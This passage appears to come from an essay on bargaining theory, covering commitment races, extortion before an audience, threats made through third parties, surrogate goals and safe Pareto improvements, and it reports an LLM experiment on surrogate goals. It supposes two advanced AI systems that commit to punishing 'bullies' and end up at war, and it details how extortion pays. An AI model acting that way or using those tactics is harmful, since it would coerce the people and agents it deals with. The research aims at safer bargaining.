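Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a more general form of this contest. He argues that agents who consider only the expected consequences of their acts will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

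The order of commitments in such a race depends on what each party had learned about the other before committing, and it can differ from their order in time. If Bob works out what Alice has bound herself to do before he chooses his own policy, he has in effect moved second.

Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself before it knows enough to do so wisely. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of which demands are reasonable, so when they meet years later, each treats the other as a bully and they go to war. Both would have been better off if they had thought for longer, but if only one waits, it may meet an agent that has already committed itself.

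Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who foolishly give way to anyone who seems committed. He argued that if he refused unfair demands with some probability, the other side couldn't gain by committing first. Another commenter, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, didn't know how to turn this answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve. Kokotajlo hopes that rational agents would handle such situations well, but isn't confident that the AI systems people actually build will.

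Yudkowsky's method would also be much worse for Bob than for someone offered $4 out of $10, who loses only $4 by refusing. Bob would have to refuse Alice more than two thirds of the time and face ruin whenever he did.

An agent can avoid giving in to other people's commitments by not looking at them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed in 2025 that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should commit itself before simulating its opponent. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster. Even if Alice and Bob both refused to look at each other's commitments, the combination of Alice's timer and Bob's refusal could still ruin Bob.

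The parties could instead agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, so that each can withdraw after seeing what the other has done. But each might then wait for the other to withdraw first.

### Extortion in front of an audience

So far, Alice has gained nothing from carrying out a threat after her target refuses. Armstrong argues that she can gain from it when other potential targets are watching, and that this makes extortion much more powerful than brinkmanship. He uses "brinkmanship" to mean threatening to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides, whereas Schelling uses it to mean creating a shared risk.

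Suppose Alice threatens 20 people and one refuses. Ruining him costs her $500 and shows the other 19 that she carries out her threats. If this raises each one's chance of paying $1,000 by three percentage points, she gains $570 on average. A single refusal then doesn't deter her, and Armstrong suggests that an extortionist might want one target to resist.

In his view, a party that wrecks deals gets no such benefit. If a company walks away from a good deal because its partner wouldn't accept an extreme price, other potential partners will offer it fewer and worse deals. This makes a commitment to reject unfair deals more credible than a commitment to refuse extortion.

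When many extortionists threaten a single target, as when terrorists threaten a government, the target has more reason to refuse because paying one would encourage the others. Each extortionist also has no other targets to impress. Armstrong thinks several outcomes could be stable when there are many extortionists and many targets. When there is only one extortionist and one target, as in the Cold War, he sees no important difference between extortion and brinkmanship.

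A commenter objected that Walmart had forced suppliers to accept very low prices by using its power as a buyer. Armstrong replied that this was closer to extortion, because a small supplier that can't sell to its only buyer goes out of business. Brinkmanship may therefore be weak only when the other parties can go elsewhere. Customers of a sole seller can't, and the seller benefits from a reputation for never lowering her price because customers then have no reason to wait for a discount.

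Alice's 20 targets could still make her threats unprofitable if enough of them refused. If she carries out every refused threat, she gains $500 overall when 13 refuse and loses $1,000 when 14 do. But each refuser loses $10,000, and most of the benefit goes to the people she would have threatened later. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners, although each would be tempted to let the others do the punishing.

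### Threatening to reward someone else

A target who plans to refuse threats may overlook threats to harm him indirectly. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a threatener who tells the target that unless he pays her a fee, she will reward another player for doing something that happens to be bad for the target.

For example, suppose Carol can open a shop on Bob's street or somewhere else, and Bob can keep his shop's prices or cut them. The table shows their profits.

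| | Carol opens elsewhere | Carol opens on Bob's street |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps his prices | Bob $10,000, Carol $5,000 | Bob $3,000, Carol $4,000 |
| Bob cuts his prices | Bob $8,000, Carol $5,000 | Bob $4,000, Carol $2,000 |

Without Alice, Carol opens elsewhere and Bob makes $10,000. Alice now commits to paying Carol $3,100 if she opens on Bob's street, unless Bob pays Alice a fee. Carol would then do better on his street whatever Bob did. If she opened there, he would cut his prices and make $4,000. Under CDT, he pays any fee below $6,000, so Alice never has to pay Carol.

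Alice can charge at most the difference between Bob's payoffs in the two equilibria. Her promise to Carol must exceed $3,000 in this case to make the new equilibrium the only one. To avoid uncertainty about what the players will do, Ramírez and colleagues restrict the analysis to games that have a single equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

Once Bob has refused, Alice has no more reason to pay Carol than she had to press the button, so she needs a way to commit to paying in advance. Ramírez and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can make such payments automatically.

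Refusing can discourage this kind of extortion too. If Alice asks for $5,000, she loses money on average when targets refuse more than about 62% of the time. But Bob's policy has to cover promises made to other people, which he may find harder to recognise as threats.

### Making failed threats less harmful

If both sides can bind themselves, threateners will sometimes carry out threats that their targets have refused. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes a way to make this less harmful. A target who cares about money and survival could also come to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A threatener who wanted the target's money could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill him. The target might still pay, but if he refused and the threatener carried out the threat, he would still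 be alive.

Bob could similarly have a computer program answer threats for him, and have it respond to a threat by Alice to burn $500 of her own money just as it would to a threat to press the button. Both threats would cost her $500 to carry out and be equally likely to succeed. If she threatened to burn the money and the program refused half the time, she would still gain an average of $250, but Bob's average loss would fall from $5,500 to $500.

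Bob has to bind himself to this arrangement beforehand. If he could take over once Alice had threatened to burn her money, CDT would recommend refusing, because the burning wouldn't hurt him. She would foresee this and go back to threatening him with the button.

The threatener must also believe that the target has the new goal. Baumann notes that the target has a reason to keep it secret, because people can't threaten a goal they don't know about. The new threat should also be about as attractive to make as the old one. If it is more attractive, the target may receive more threats, and if it is less attractive, threateners may punish him for adopting the goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as a further obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is.

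*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they respond to ordinary threats. Each of its 101 scenarios included an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount. Explaining the idea in a single prompt worked poorly. Further training on suitable responses worked much better, as did a procedure that used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and answer the rewritten version. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behavior.

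The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. They tested whether the models treated the two kinds of threat alike, but not whether a threatener would believe that they do and threaten to burn money instead, which is what would protect Bob.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. These changes leave every party at least as well off as before, no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved. Alice and Bob could therefore both accept such a change even if each expected to win the original contest.

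*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players first commit to producing the payoffs in the last column, then write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of doing it.

| What they choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
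| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This preserves the relative sizes of the gains and losses, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should expect the other to play as before. Nobody ends up with less, and the worst outcome is much less bad. This is possible because one player has an additional option that gives the other player 8 and himself nothing. He would never choose it on his own, but they can agree to use it and share the 8.

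Alice and Bob can't achieve this only by paying each other. They have a total of $20,000 both when she makes no threat and when he pays, so in those two outcomes neither can become richer without making the other poorer. If Bob's payoffs in both outcomes have to stay the same, preserving the relative sizes of his losses means a refused threat must still cost him $10,000.

In such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose involving an outsider. Alice and Bob could agree that if Bob refuses her threat, she will pay the outsider $500 instead of pressing the button, and Bob will pay the outsider $10,000. They each lose what they would have lost if she had pressed it, so neither has a new reason to threaten, pay or refuse. But nothing is destroyed, so the outsider will pay in advance for the chance to receive $10,500. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of a refused threat, he might pay up to $1,050,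 which gives Alice and Bob $525 each. Bob would still lose $10,000 if he refused. Alice and Bob must also prevent the outsider from influencing them, since he profits when Bob refuses.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method for computer programs that act for their owners. If their usual strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs "renegotiate" and replace it with one that is better for both owners.

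The parties still have to agree on which improvement to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements available much more often but also tended to make agreement harder, because the players could then compete over the gains. Alice could demand $1,000 of the outsider's $1,050 and refuse to sign for less. That would be brinkmanship in Armstrong's sense, but if Bob turned her down, both of them would be no worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement.
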